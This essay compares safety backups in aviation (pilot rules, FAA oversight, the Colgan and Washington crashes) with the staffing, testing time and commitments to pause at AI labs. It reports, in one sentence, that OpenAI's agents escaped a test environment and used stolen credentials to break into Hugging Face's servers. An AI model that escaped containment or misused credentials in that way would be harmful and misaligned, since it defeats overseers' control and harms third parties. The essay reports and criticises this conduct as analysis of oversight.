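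For about 40 years, the FAA let some owners of Cessna Citation 500-series private jets fly alone, although the aircraft were certified for two pilots. It ended this exemption in September 2026, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, 2026). The German news site aero.de attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions (*FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets*, 2026). Private flying is much less closely supervised than airline flying, so the accidents are weak evidence about the safety of a future single-pilot airliner. The breaches are more relevant, because when a regulator accepts conditions in place of a person, somebody has to check that operators meet them.

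### How a backup can make things worse

The flight engineer's removal would be easier to understand if some backups add no safety. In his argument about guards at nuclear sites, Sagan gives three ways a backup can reduce safety.

A new backup can fail together with the original safeguard, and it may also create a new danger. For example, an extra guard at a nuclear site could steal from it.

Controllers, like guards, may shirk when someone else is also watching. At Washington, the helicopter crew had said they could see the airplane and would avoid it. The NTSB thought this made the controller comfortable dividing his attention among other aircraft.

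**Riskier operation.** An organization may respond to a new safeguard by working faster or closer to the limit, gaining output instead of safety. Washington's tower did roughly this when it relied on helicopter pilots to watch for airplanes. Keeping every helicopter a fixed distance from every airplane would have meant holding some helicopters back. With pilots looking out for each other, the tower could handle more traffic, but it came to depend on a check that was weak at night.

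These mechanisms don't make removing a safety role safe by default. Washington's second controller would have reduced the first one's workload rather than encouraged him to shirk. An organization used to running close to the limit may also not slow down when it loses the backup.

### A test for a real safeguard

Sagan's three mechanisms can be combined into a test. Suppose an operation produces n errors a year. The first checker misses a fraction q of them, and the backup misses a fraction r of those that reach it. The number that get through is n × q × r. After the backup has gone, all three values may change, to n′, q′ and r′, where r′ is the fraction missed by whatever replaces the backup. If nothing does, r′ is 1. The role was a real safeguard if

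n′ × q′ × r′ > n × q × r.

Shared failures push r toward 1, so the backup catches little. If the first checker had been shirking, q′ will be lower than q. If the backup had encouraged riskier operation, n′ may be lower than n.

Suppose the backup misses 3 in 10 of the errors that reach it. Removing it lets 3.3 times as many errors through if nothing else changes. Even if the first checker then misses half the share of errors it used to, and greater caution across the organization reduces the number of errors made by a third, 11% more errors get through than with the backup. Removing even a mediocre backup is therefore safe only if people change their behavior a great deal or something else catches the errors it caught.

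The helicopter controller at Washington passes this test, at least for that evening's traffic. Nothing replaced the role, and the remaining controller probably missed more because he had more to do. We can't tell for Lexington. A second controller working downstairs would have had almost no chance of seeing the mistake, so r was close to 1, and the answer depends on whether the first controller would have used the time this freed up to watch the runway. The flight engineer probably fails the test on the aircraft that airlines flew with two pilots, because automation and a redesigned cockpit kept r′ low. EASA found that nobody could yet demonstrate r′ for a single-pilot airliner, and an AI lab that replaced human evaluators with AI systems would need to estimate it too.

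How much a safety role adds can also change from hour to hour. A separate helicopter controller adds little when there is one helicopter but a great deal when there are five. An average over quiet and busy periods would understate the role's usefulness, so the test has to cover the conditions in which the backup matters most.

Accidents are too rare to provide these numbers. An organization could instead record the errors that only the backup caught, then run comparable shifts with and without the role and count near misses. Washington's tower could have made a rough version of this comparison from its daily log if it had kept requiring supervisors to record when they combined the positions.

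## How regulators responded, and what the rules achieved

The third premise is that firms don't restore weakened safety checks unless someone forces them to. Regional airlines are a good test. After the Colgan crash, the FAA first asked them to adopt safety improvements voluntarily, and a year later Congress made many of the same measures compulsory.

### One rulebook for large and small airlines

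Regulators had already tightened the rules for small airlines once. Until the mid-1990s, carriers flying aircraft with 30 or fewer seats could follow the looser rules of Part 135, as Continental Express did in 1991. The FAA then moved scheduled carriers whose aircraft had 10 or more seats to Part 121, which required small carriers to employ licensed dispatchers, among other things. The pilots' union had campaigned for the change under the slogan "one level of safety". Randolph Babbitt, who led that campaign and was running the FAA by 2009, told Congress that regional and major airlines now met the same standards.

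The common standard, though, required first officers to have only a commercial license and 250 flight hours, while captains needed an airline transport pilot license, which takes at least 1,500 hours. All six fatal regional accidents between 2003 and 2009 happened under these rules.

### Asking airlines to volunteer

In June 2009, four months after the Colgan crash, the FAA announced a Call to Action, a plan of ten initiatives on pilot training, fatigue, hiring and safety programs. *Progress and Challenges With FAA's Call to Action for Airline Safety* (Scovel, 2010) found that seven months later, eight of the ten were behind schedule or missing their goals.

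The FAA had asked 98 airlines for written commitments, and 80 replied. Of these, 46 said they already asked pilot applicants to disclose their full FAA history, including failed tests, and another 20 promised to expand their record checks. Most airlines therefore either had the safeguard already or agreed to it when asked, which is better than the third premise predicts, although asking applicants for their records costs very little.

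Airlines were less willing to pay for a program that routinely analyzes data from flight recorders to find risky flying before it causes an accident. Fourteen already had one and 41 planned one, but 22 had no plans, and 12 said they were too small or couldn't afford it. The FAA also wanted large airlines to make sure their regional partners adopted their best safety practices. Thirty-five said their contracts already provided for this, and only one made a new commitment.

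Scovel found that the FAA hadn't followed up on any of the replies, so it couldn't tell which promises the airlines kept.

The FAA also sent inspectors to check every stage of pilot training, but gave them a questionnaire that could hardly reveal a bad program. They observed 2,419 tests and training sessions, and the questionnaire didn't ask whether the pilots had passed. At one airline, an inspector confirmed that the training met the rules while noting that a captain had crashed the simulator during a standard departure. More than 40% of all answers were "not applicable".

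Even so, the review found that 9 of 85 airlines had no system for tracking and retraining weak pilots. At three of the five regional airlines Scovel's own staff visited, the scheduling department had no automated warning against pairing two pilots in remedial training. Such a crew would meet the legal requirement for two pilots but have very little backup.

### What Congress made compulsory

In August 2010, Congress passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act, which ordered the FAA to write binding rules on most of these subjects. The table lists the rules alongside the two earlier efforts.

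| Measure | In force | Backup it protects | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 121 for small airlines | Mid-1990s | Dispatchers, pilot training, maintenance inspection | Numbers, qualifications and processes |
| Call to Action | 2009 | Hiring checks, flight data analysis | Nothing binding |
| 1,500-hour rule | 2013 | The first officer | A qualification |
| Rest rules | 2014 | The alertness of both pilots | Hours of rest and duty |
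| Safety management systems | 2018 | The airline's own search for hazards | A process |
| Pilot records database | Phased in, 2021–24 | Checks on new pilots | A process |

The four rules that followed the act are all meant to strengthen existing checks, and none requires an airline to create a new safety post. This approach fits the accidents, because the cockpits had the required two pilots.

The FAA's 1,500-hour rule, issued in July 2013, requires first officers to hold the same class of license as captains. It allows a restricted license at 750 hours for military pilots, 1,000 for graduates with a bachelor's degree in aviation, and 1,250 for those with a two-year aviation degree. Under the act, the license requirement would take effect after three years whether or not the FAA had finished writing the details, so opponents could not benefit from delay.

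Airlines had benefited from earlier delays in updating the rest rules for pilots. The FAA's rules dated from 1937 and were last revised in 1985, and the agency had withdrawn a 1995 proposal because of what Scovel called "overwhelming industry opposition". The old rules let a pilot start a flight after eight hours of uninterrupted rest in the previous 24. The new ones, in force since January 2014, require ten hours off, with the chance to sleep for eight. They also limit a pilot's working day to between 9 and 14 hours, depending on when it starts and how many flights it includes. The number of flights matters most at regional airlines, where pilots often fly many short ones in a day.

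These limits wouldn't have kept either Colgan pilot off the flight, and they don't restrict commuting. The rules also require pilots to confirm that they are fit to fly, but a pilot who can't afford a hotel room near the airport still has a reason to say yes. In July 2026, after recent litigation, the FAA proposed overriding state and local laws on meal and rest breaks for Part 121 crews (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Federal Standard for Crew Breaks*). That would stop states from adding their own protections.

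Colgan's captain had disclosed only one of his three failed FAA tests when he applied. Babbitt explained that airlines had to obtain five years of records from a pilot's previous employers, but could see failed FAA tests only if the applicant waived privacy rights. Congress ordered a single database of pilot records in 2010. The FAA didn't issue the rule for it until 2021, and airlines didn't have to rely on it fully until 2024.

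The FAA's slow work on the database probably did some harm. In February 2019, an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed near Houston, killing all three people on board. The first officer, who was flying, had about 5,000 hours of experience, but he had failed a series of tests at earlier jobs and concealed some of that history. The NTSB listed the FAA's delay as a contributing factor. Although this was not a regional flight, it shows why requiring a minimum number of hours can't replace checking a pilot's record.

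Since 2018, every Part 121 airline has had to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, assessing them, and checking that the remedies work. One named executive is accountable for it. In principle, this makes an airline assess the risks of a major change before making it. But the airline does the assessment itself, and the rule lets it decide how many people the work needs.

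### Pilot pay before and after 2013

The FAA has no authority over pilots' pay, so none of these rules set it, but the 1,500-hour rule probably raised it. Before the rule, an airline short of pilots could hire people with 250 hours. Afterward, it had to compete for pilots with more flight hours.

The effect on pay took time to appear. In its 2017 letter, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General estimated that regional first officers earned an average of $44,260 in 2015. The 2009 average was $36,108, so pay had risen about 23%, or 11% after inflation. The comparison is rough because the 2009 average came from only two airlines. At three of the five companies in the 2015 sample, first officers still earned less than the 2009 average, and one pilot made $20,026.

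Pay then rose quickly for new pilots. Between August 2015 and early 2017, 11 of the 15 large regional airlines increased their starting rates. One raised its rate from $22.95 to $40 per flight hour, or from about $20,700 to $36,000 a year for a pilot paid for 900 hours. Thirteen advertised signing bonuses of $2,000 to $22,100. In 2022, the three regional airlines that American owns began paying new first officers about $90 an hour, or about $81,000 a year for the same hours, partly through a temporary premium. One of the three, PSA, agreed to further binding pay increases with its pilots this autumn, in a contract that runs to April 2030, according to Aero Crew News' *ALPA Pilots at PSA Airlines Secure Contract Extension and New Pay Scales* (2026).

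The rule was one of several causes. Larger airlines were hiring, mainly from the regionals. One regional airline began 2015 with 980 pilots and lost 199 of them during the year. Restrictive labor contracts also held pay back for a time. At one airline, it took eight years to agree on a new contract. But the rule prevented airlines from responding to a shortage in the usual way, by accepting less experienced pilots.

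Higher pay should make it easier for a first officer to rent a room or turn down a flight when ill, although nobody has measured whether it has reduced accidents. Airlines also lost experience because good pilots soon left for better-paid jobs. First officers in the 2015 sample had been with their airlines for only 3.7 years on average, and 1.6 years at one company.

### Service to small communities

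Regional airlines say that small cities have lost their flights because of the rule. Some direct evidence supports this. Republic flew less for its mainline partners in late 2015 because it didn't have enough pilots, and Delta sued a Republic subsidiary for failing to keep to its schedule. Airline officials told the auditors that the hours requirement and the new rest rules had both reduced the supply of pilots.

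Regional airlines' share of US departures fell sharply only after 2019. Many mainline pilots had taken early retirement during the pandemic, and when travel recovered, mainline airlines replaced them with pilots from the regionals. The 1,500-hour rule made those regional pilots slower to replace, but it had been in force for six years before the decline began.

Airlines also drop small cities for commercial reasons. A February 2013 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, which predates the rule, reported that Delta, after merging with Northwest, announced it would suspend regional service to 24 smaller markets. So the rule probably caused only some of the lost service.

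Losing flights can also make travel less safe. As Savage pointed out, cheap fares draw people off the roads. The opposite happens if a town loses its flights and people drive to a distant airport.

A pilot shortage caused by the price of training can also be remedied without changing the minimum flight hours. Halldale Group's *Bill Aims to Close Pilot Training Gap* reports that the Regional Airline Association is supporting a bill to expand federal aid for student pilots.

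### Fatal accidents since 2009

The six regional accidents from January 2003 to February 2009 killed 155 people. Between the Colgan crash and the January 2025 collision in Washington, accidents on Part 121 passenger flights killed two passengers, one on a Southwest jet in 2018 and one on a PenAir turboprop in Alaska in 2019.

Most of this improvement can't be due to the 1,500-hour rule, because the accidents stopped more than four years before the rule began. The six accidents had come about 15 months apart on average. At that rate, the chance of none in the 53 months between the Colgan crash and July 2013, when the rule took effect, would have been about 1 in 40. So something had probably changed already, though part of the improvement may just be the end of an unlucky run.

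Several things could have helped in those years. Airlines and the FAA paid close attention to regional flying, and some carriers improved their training. Colgan added parts of Continental's cockpit teamwork training to its own after the NTSB found Colgan's weaker. Large airlines also hired very few pilots after the 2008 recession, so regional crews stayed in their jobs and gained experience without any rule requiring it.

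We can't learn much about these rules from the Washington collision either, since the NTSB found no fault with the PSA pilots' qualifications. But the aftermath is relevant to the third premise because, although the FAA quickly restricted helicopters near the airport, it needed pushing on much of the rest. By September 2026, the NTSB was still dissatisfied with the FAA's response to a third of the 33 recommendations it had received, and Congress hadn't yet agreed on a bill, according to Funk (2026), in *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision*.

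### The dispute over 1,500 hours

Pilots' unions and the families of the Colgan victims defend the rule mainly on its record. Senator John Thune proposed loosening it during an earlier debate on FAA legislation. The pilots' union ALPA replied that there had been no Part 121 airline fatalities since Congress enacted the requirements in 2010, according to the aviation magazine FLYING. The two passenger deaths and the Washington collision came after that reply. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell claimed that commercial aviation fatalities fell by over 99% after the rule took effect, compared with the two decades before. She wrote this after the Washington collision, but her figure must exclude its 67 deaths. If it included them, a 99% fall would require at least 6,700 deaths in the earlier period, several times the real number.

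The rule's effect in a pilot shortage is a better argument for it than the accident record. Before 2013, regional airlines often set their own hiring minimums above the FAA's, so a legal minimum wouldn't have made much difference in ordinary times. In a shortage, an airline has to choose between canceling flights and lowering its standards, and without a rule the quality of the second pilot would fall just when the airline was under the most pressure.

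Opponents reply that total hours are a poor measure of quality. Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours. Airlines told the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that some recruits had spent their hours on flying that didn't prepare them for airline work. At five of the six airlines the office examined, between 11% and 26% of new pilots failed to complete their initial training in 2015. Those airlines had to add training sessions, which delayed some new pilots' first passenger flights. But the office's letter gives no failure rates from before the rule, so we can't tell whether they had risen.

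It is unclear whether the rule made new first officers more experienced. Training researchers examined the records of 6,734 pilots hired after August 1, 2013. Their *Pilot Source Study 2015*, which the letter summarizes, found that these pilots had significantly more hours than those hired before the change. The auditors' own data from three airlines seem to show the opposite. Among newly hired pilots, the share with fewer than 1,500 hours rose from 7% in 2013 to almost 30% in 2015, while the share with more than 3,000 fell from 38% to 21%.

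Both findings can be true because the researchers compared pilots hired before and after the rule, while the auditors followed changes from the year it took effect. Airlines may have hired the most experienced candidates first and then turned to graduates with restricted licenses. Restricted licenses made up 10% of the airline transport licenses the FAA issued in 2014 and 17% of those it issued during most of 2016.

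Recruits' multi-engine experience also declined. At two airlines, the share of recruits with 50 hours or less in multi-engine aircraft rose from 3% to 16% in two years. Pilots can collect 1,500 hours cheaply by flying small single-engine planes, and a rule that counts total hours encourages them to do so. The rule also requires 50 multi-engine hours, but airlines can provide any hours a recruit lacks.

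The FAA could have settled some of this by studying its own rule, but it told the auditors that it lacked the expertise to do so and had no plans to try. On the available evidence, I think the rule stopped airlines from staffing the cockpit with very inexperienced pilots and helped raise pilots' pay. We still don't know whether 1,500 hours prevents more accidents than, say, 1,000 hours of better training.

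### What the rules left out

None of these rules deals with the contracts that set regional airlines' incentives. In the Call to Action, the FAA had promised to work toward getting the authority to review them. According to a 2013 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, the FAA dropped the idea because it believed the largest airlines had already improved cooperation with their partners. The department reviews some agreements for their effect on competition, but only when both airlines are large. The auditors calculated that this would have covered about 22% of active agreements in 2012, and the department didn't keep a list of them.

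The FAA can require a rested first officer with 1,500 flight hours, but the airline still earns extra for leaving on time under a contract the FAA has never reviewed. In 2009, participants at the FAA's safety forums said that economic issues could influence decisions about safety programs.

The FAA has also been poor at noticing when an airline is in financial trouble. Republic filed for bankruptcy in 2016, a few months after cutting flights for lack of pilots. FAA inspectors hadn't recognized the signs of distress or marked the airline's finances as a risk, and the filing caught one FAA office "off guard", according to an Inspector General's report described by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The FAA accepted the report's recommendations and planned to act on them in 2018. If Rose was right that smaller airlines have more accidents after financially bad years, inspectors should be watching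 small airlines in financial trouble most closely.

Good finances don't guarantee good oversight either. SkyWest is highly profitable, but in 2025 the DOT Office of Inspector General criticized the FAA office that supervises its maintenance. For more than four years, that office had failed to resolve problems with SkyWest's "remote return to service" practices for approving aircraft to fly again after maintenance. The office's managers had told inspectors to secure compliance with a method that wasn't in FAA guidance, and inspectors didn't always recognize repeat violations.

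The auditors blamed turnover among the office's leaders and staff, poor communication, and slow access to SkyWest's data. SkyWest answered most requests promptly, but some took between 60 and nearly 120 days, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report Criticizes FAA Oversight of SkyWest*. The FAA agreed with six of the seven recommendations but rejected the other, a uniform procedure for late data, as impractical. It said each office would instead review its own procedure by June 2026. The Inspector General's office lists all seven recommendations as open.

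SkyWest replied that safety was its highest priority, that the findings concerned the FAA's local office, and that it had taken many steps to help that office. The audit shows that an independent check can weaken for years at a financially healthy airline, for reasons that have more to do with the regulator than with the airline's costs. It doesn't show that SkyWest saved money on maintenance or that its aircraft were unsafe. Auditors had also found similar failings in the oversight of American, Southwest and Allegiant, so the problem isn't specific to regional airlines.

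### The rule under Bryan Bedford

The FAA's current head, Bryan Bedford, ran Republic for many years and has long disliked the 1,500-hour rule. In 2014 he called it "largely inflexible and arbitrary", as Plane & Pilot reported in *Bedford Confirmed to Lead FAA Amid Turmoil*. In 2022, Republic asked the FAA to let its pilots qualify with 750 hours, the same minimum as military pilots, if they met certain other requirements. The FAA refused, saying that an exemption for one airline was the wrong way to decide whether fewer hours were appropriate, according to Good Morning America.

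President Trump nominated Bedford to lead the FAA in 2025. At his Senate hearing that June, Bedford declined to promise to keep the rule and said he didn't believe "safety is static" (Michigan Public, *Senators grill Trump's FAA nominee over past effort to alter pilot certification*, 2025). A relative of one of the Colgan victims told Spectrum News (2025) that the families opposed him for this reason. Senator Tammy Duckworth called well-trained pilots "our last line of defense" and voted against him. The Senate confirmed him in July, 53 to 43.

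In his written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, Bedford said he would not authorize any change that compromised safety, and that any decision on flight hours would rest on data and go through "a transparent rulemaking process". He also said he supported keeping two pilots in the cockpit and knew of no technology likely to make single-pilot airliners possible within five to ten years. When senators asked him to stay out of any petition from Republic on the rule, he said only that he would follow the ethics rules.

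The dispute has since moved to Bedford's finances. He had agreed to sell his Republic shares by October 7, 2025, but didn't finish selling them until February 20, 2026, after Republic had merged with Mesa and gone public. In an April letter, Cantwell, Duckworth and Senator Edward Markey asked the Inspector General to investigate (Office of Senator Duckworth, 2026). They wrote that the sale may have been worth more than $25 million, and cited his "efforts to undo" the 1,500-hour rule as a reason for their concern about conflicts of interest. Bedford had told senators in December that he always intended to sell after the merger, and that there was no market for the shares while the company was private. The senators point out that he had sold at least $1 million of them in October 2025.

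For about seven months, the head of the agency that inspects regional airlines owned part of one of them, Republic. That is hard to reconcile with independent oversight, though the letter doesn't show that he used his position to help the airline.

No change to the rule had been reported by December 2026. The 1,500-hour figure comes from the 2010 act, so Bedford can't abolish it on his own. But the act lets the FAA give pilots credit for approved training, and he could use that power to let more of them qualify with fewer hours.

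## Are AI labs cutting evaluation and oversight staff?

No public count shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind employs fewer staff who test and monitor models, or who can hold back a release, than it did two years ago. There is better evidence that OpenAI gives its safety staff less time for each model and has put them under an executive who also runs research.

A lab can weaken its checks in five ways. It can employ fewer checkers, make them answer to people who want the model finished, give them less time, take away their power to stop a release, or let fewer outsiders examine its work. A lab can improve on one of these while getting worse on another. If it doubles its evaluators but cuts the testing period from three months to one, each model gets a third less evaluator time.

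### Counting the safety staff

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March, gives a rough estimate of safety staffing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. OpenAI reportedly had around 200 of them and xAI two or three, which would leave about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Mentat points out that the count doesn't define a safety role, and that research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and policy work are different jobs.

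*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, because it covers only technical safety research. The broader count for OpenAI is 13 times as large. The choice of definition therefore changes the count far more than a normal year of hiring or cuts would, so we can't find the trend by comparing one count with the other.

One estimate does follow the same group over time. In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16 in a few months. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The company's total staff grew from 770 in November 2023 to 1,700 in October 2024, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. On these figures, the share working on AGI safety fell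 from roughly 4% to 1%.

The company did lose safety staff, but most of them resigned, and it could have afforded to keep 14 researchers when it was more than doubling its payroll.

Job advertisements give some idea of what happened next. In *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours noted in 2025 that it had seen fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, looked at all the labs' open roles in early March 2026. In a year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

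Denain and Hutcheson had no separate category for safety, and they warn that job advertisements show which jobs a company wants to fill, not whom it already employs. Safety staff can also become a smaller share of a company while their number holds steady or grows. OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall by nearly half without anyone losing a job. Their work might still get harder, since a bigger company probably builds more that needs checking.

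Anthropic was also hiring in July 2026, with 32 openings for people to prevent dangerous misuse of its models, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* puts the salaries in the mid-six figures. Many of these jobs are for enforcement analysts, who deal with misuse such as attempts to get help with nuclear or chemical weapons. This work is oversight, but it mostly catches abuse of models already in use and doesn't decide whether a model is fit to release.

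OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 a year for its head of preparedness, who is responsible for catastrophic risks. In February 2026 it hired someone from Anthropic for the job, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026). If all 200 of OpenAI's safety staff earned that much, they would cost about $111 million a year, which is small compared with the company's revenue. The hire is better evidence of what OpenAI would pay than of growth in the field, because it moved someone from one AI lab to another.

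xAI is at the other extreme. Besides its tiny safety team, EA Crux Project's *Lab Safety Culture* notes that it released its Grok 4 model without any safety documentation. Without an earlier count, we can't tell whether xAI cut a larger team or never built one.

Meta is the clearest case of a company replacing human reviewers, although most of the reviews concerned its apps, not its AI models. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which check new features for privacy risks and harm to users. Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. Business Insider reported that in October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization and told staff that automation had reduced the number of people it needed there.

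Meta's stated reason was efficiency, which is closer to cost than any reason OpenAI or Anthropic has given. The change could be harmless, like the removal of the flight engineer. Whether it is depends on how many problems the automated reviews miss that people would have caught, which outsiders can't check.

### Four teams at OpenAI

Most reports of disbanded safety teams concern OpenAI, and Gizmodo has remarked on how often the company loses its safety leaders. The table gives the four main cases.

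| Team | Its job | What happened | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024 | Integration with other research |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Dissolved in October 2024, members moved to other teams | None reported, but its leader had resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting safe and trustworthy AI development | Dissolved in February 2026, members reassigned | Routine reorganization |
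| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Closer integration of safety with model development |

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in the same month that both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team had never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it.

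Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness at OpenAI, gave different reasons for leaving, saying he wanted to publish more freely and work on problems affecting the whole industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. His complaint about limits on publishing concerns the independence of safety staff rather than their number.

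Some of Brundage's projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. Sixteen months later, OpenAI dissolved that team too (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026. OpenAI therefore had to reassign some of the same work twice in a year and a half, and each move risks losing people who understand it.

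These three teams did research or gave advice. None was mainly responsible for testing models before release, so their loss is only weak evidence that release checks got weaker. The changes in summer 2026 affected those checks more directly.

In July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left OpenAI. The company put his teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president who was also head of alignment, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems under her. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described this as a merger of safety and research under a new vice president role. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, attributed the change to speed, telling Wired that "we are training models at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had shortened as a result, and that coordinating safety work had become harder.

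In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks before that, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams took over the team's work, with different people responsible for biological risks and for hacking. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The company reportedly called this "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

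OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI's ability to improve itself, all reporting to Jain. According to Calcalist, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the reorganization would integrate research, safety and security more deeply with model development.

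Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they differ on whether those leaders still form a team. The difference matters because someone has to consider all of a model's dangers together and, according to OpenAI, Jain does this.

A reorganization that keeps everyone employed saves little on salaries, even if it is called "streamlining". The bigger worry is that safety staff could lose independence. A safety head whose boss also manages research is in a similar position to an airline's own maintenance inspector. Evaluators who work alongside developers may also come to share their assumptions, and so miss the same errors.

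A good argument for integration, though, is that evaluators who follow a model through training can find problems while they are still easy to fix, whereas a separate team may see the finished model only shortly before launch. When releases come quickly, an independent team could find problems too late. OpenAI's arrangement could work if the evaluators can still overrule the developers.

Frequent leadership changes make that harder. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. Auditors blamed similar turnover for the FAA's weak oversight of SkyWest's maintenance. A new safety head may know less about earlier promises and near misses and have less standing to delay a launch.

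### The October dismissals and a resignation

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said it had "parted ways" with them after an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

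The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that they made their case in a letter that they sent to the company's leadership and published.

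Neither side gave cost or speed as the reason for the dismissals, and the three researchers made up about 1.5% of OpenAI's estimated safety staff. The effect on those who remain may matter more, because they can still raise concerns but doing so starts to look risky. The researchers feared that the way the company talked about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Colgan sent its pilots a comparable message in 2009, when it told them that most of their recent fatigue calls were frivolous.

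However, a lab has secrets that an outside evaluator shouldn't receive, and it can't let each employee decide what to share. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three disclosed, so outsiders can't judge whether the company was punishing a leak or an inconvenient check.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at about the same time and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that the stakes of the resulting failures are rising as AI becomes more capable (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). He later told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

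Robinson thinks AI companies should learn safety redundancy from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He thought his colleagues worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

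OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's essay is the view of one former employee, and people who resign in protest tend to be less satisfied than their colleagues. But he saw the work firsthand, and his complaint about pace matches what Chen said in July while defending the company. More layers would help only if they fail for different reasons. Sagan's warning that extra guards may share a weakness also came from nuclear sites.

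### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 launch, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, a job that would take people weeks, so a shorter testing period doesn't always mean a weaker evaluation. But these tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. If testers needed two months of exploring GPT-4 to discover an unexpected ability, they would probably miss it in a week.

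It is unclear how long testing takes now. Chen's remark that release cycles had "come down greatly" suggests the pressure has grown, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades the labs on safety, told Fortune (2025) that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to spend less time on safety so they can release products before their competitors. He blamed a lack of regulation.

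A lab in a hurry might hire an excellent evaluator at a high salary and still launch before the evaluator finishes. Such a lab is more like a captain rushing to earn an on-time bonus than an airline saving money on first officers.

### Promises to stop

Some labs have written policies on when they would hold back a model. These matter to safety staff because an evaluator can point to a rule instead of having to persuade an executive.

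Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would halt development if its models became too capable for it to control. In February 2026 the company replaced this promise with nonbinding roadmaps and a more flexible framework. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to keep a one-sided commitment while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI had similarly revised its own framework in April 2025 to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

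The stated reason in each case was competition, not the cost of safety work. Anthropic's argument has some force, because a lab that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. But it also means the promise no longer holds in a close race, when staff would need it most. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the wider pattern as a retreat.

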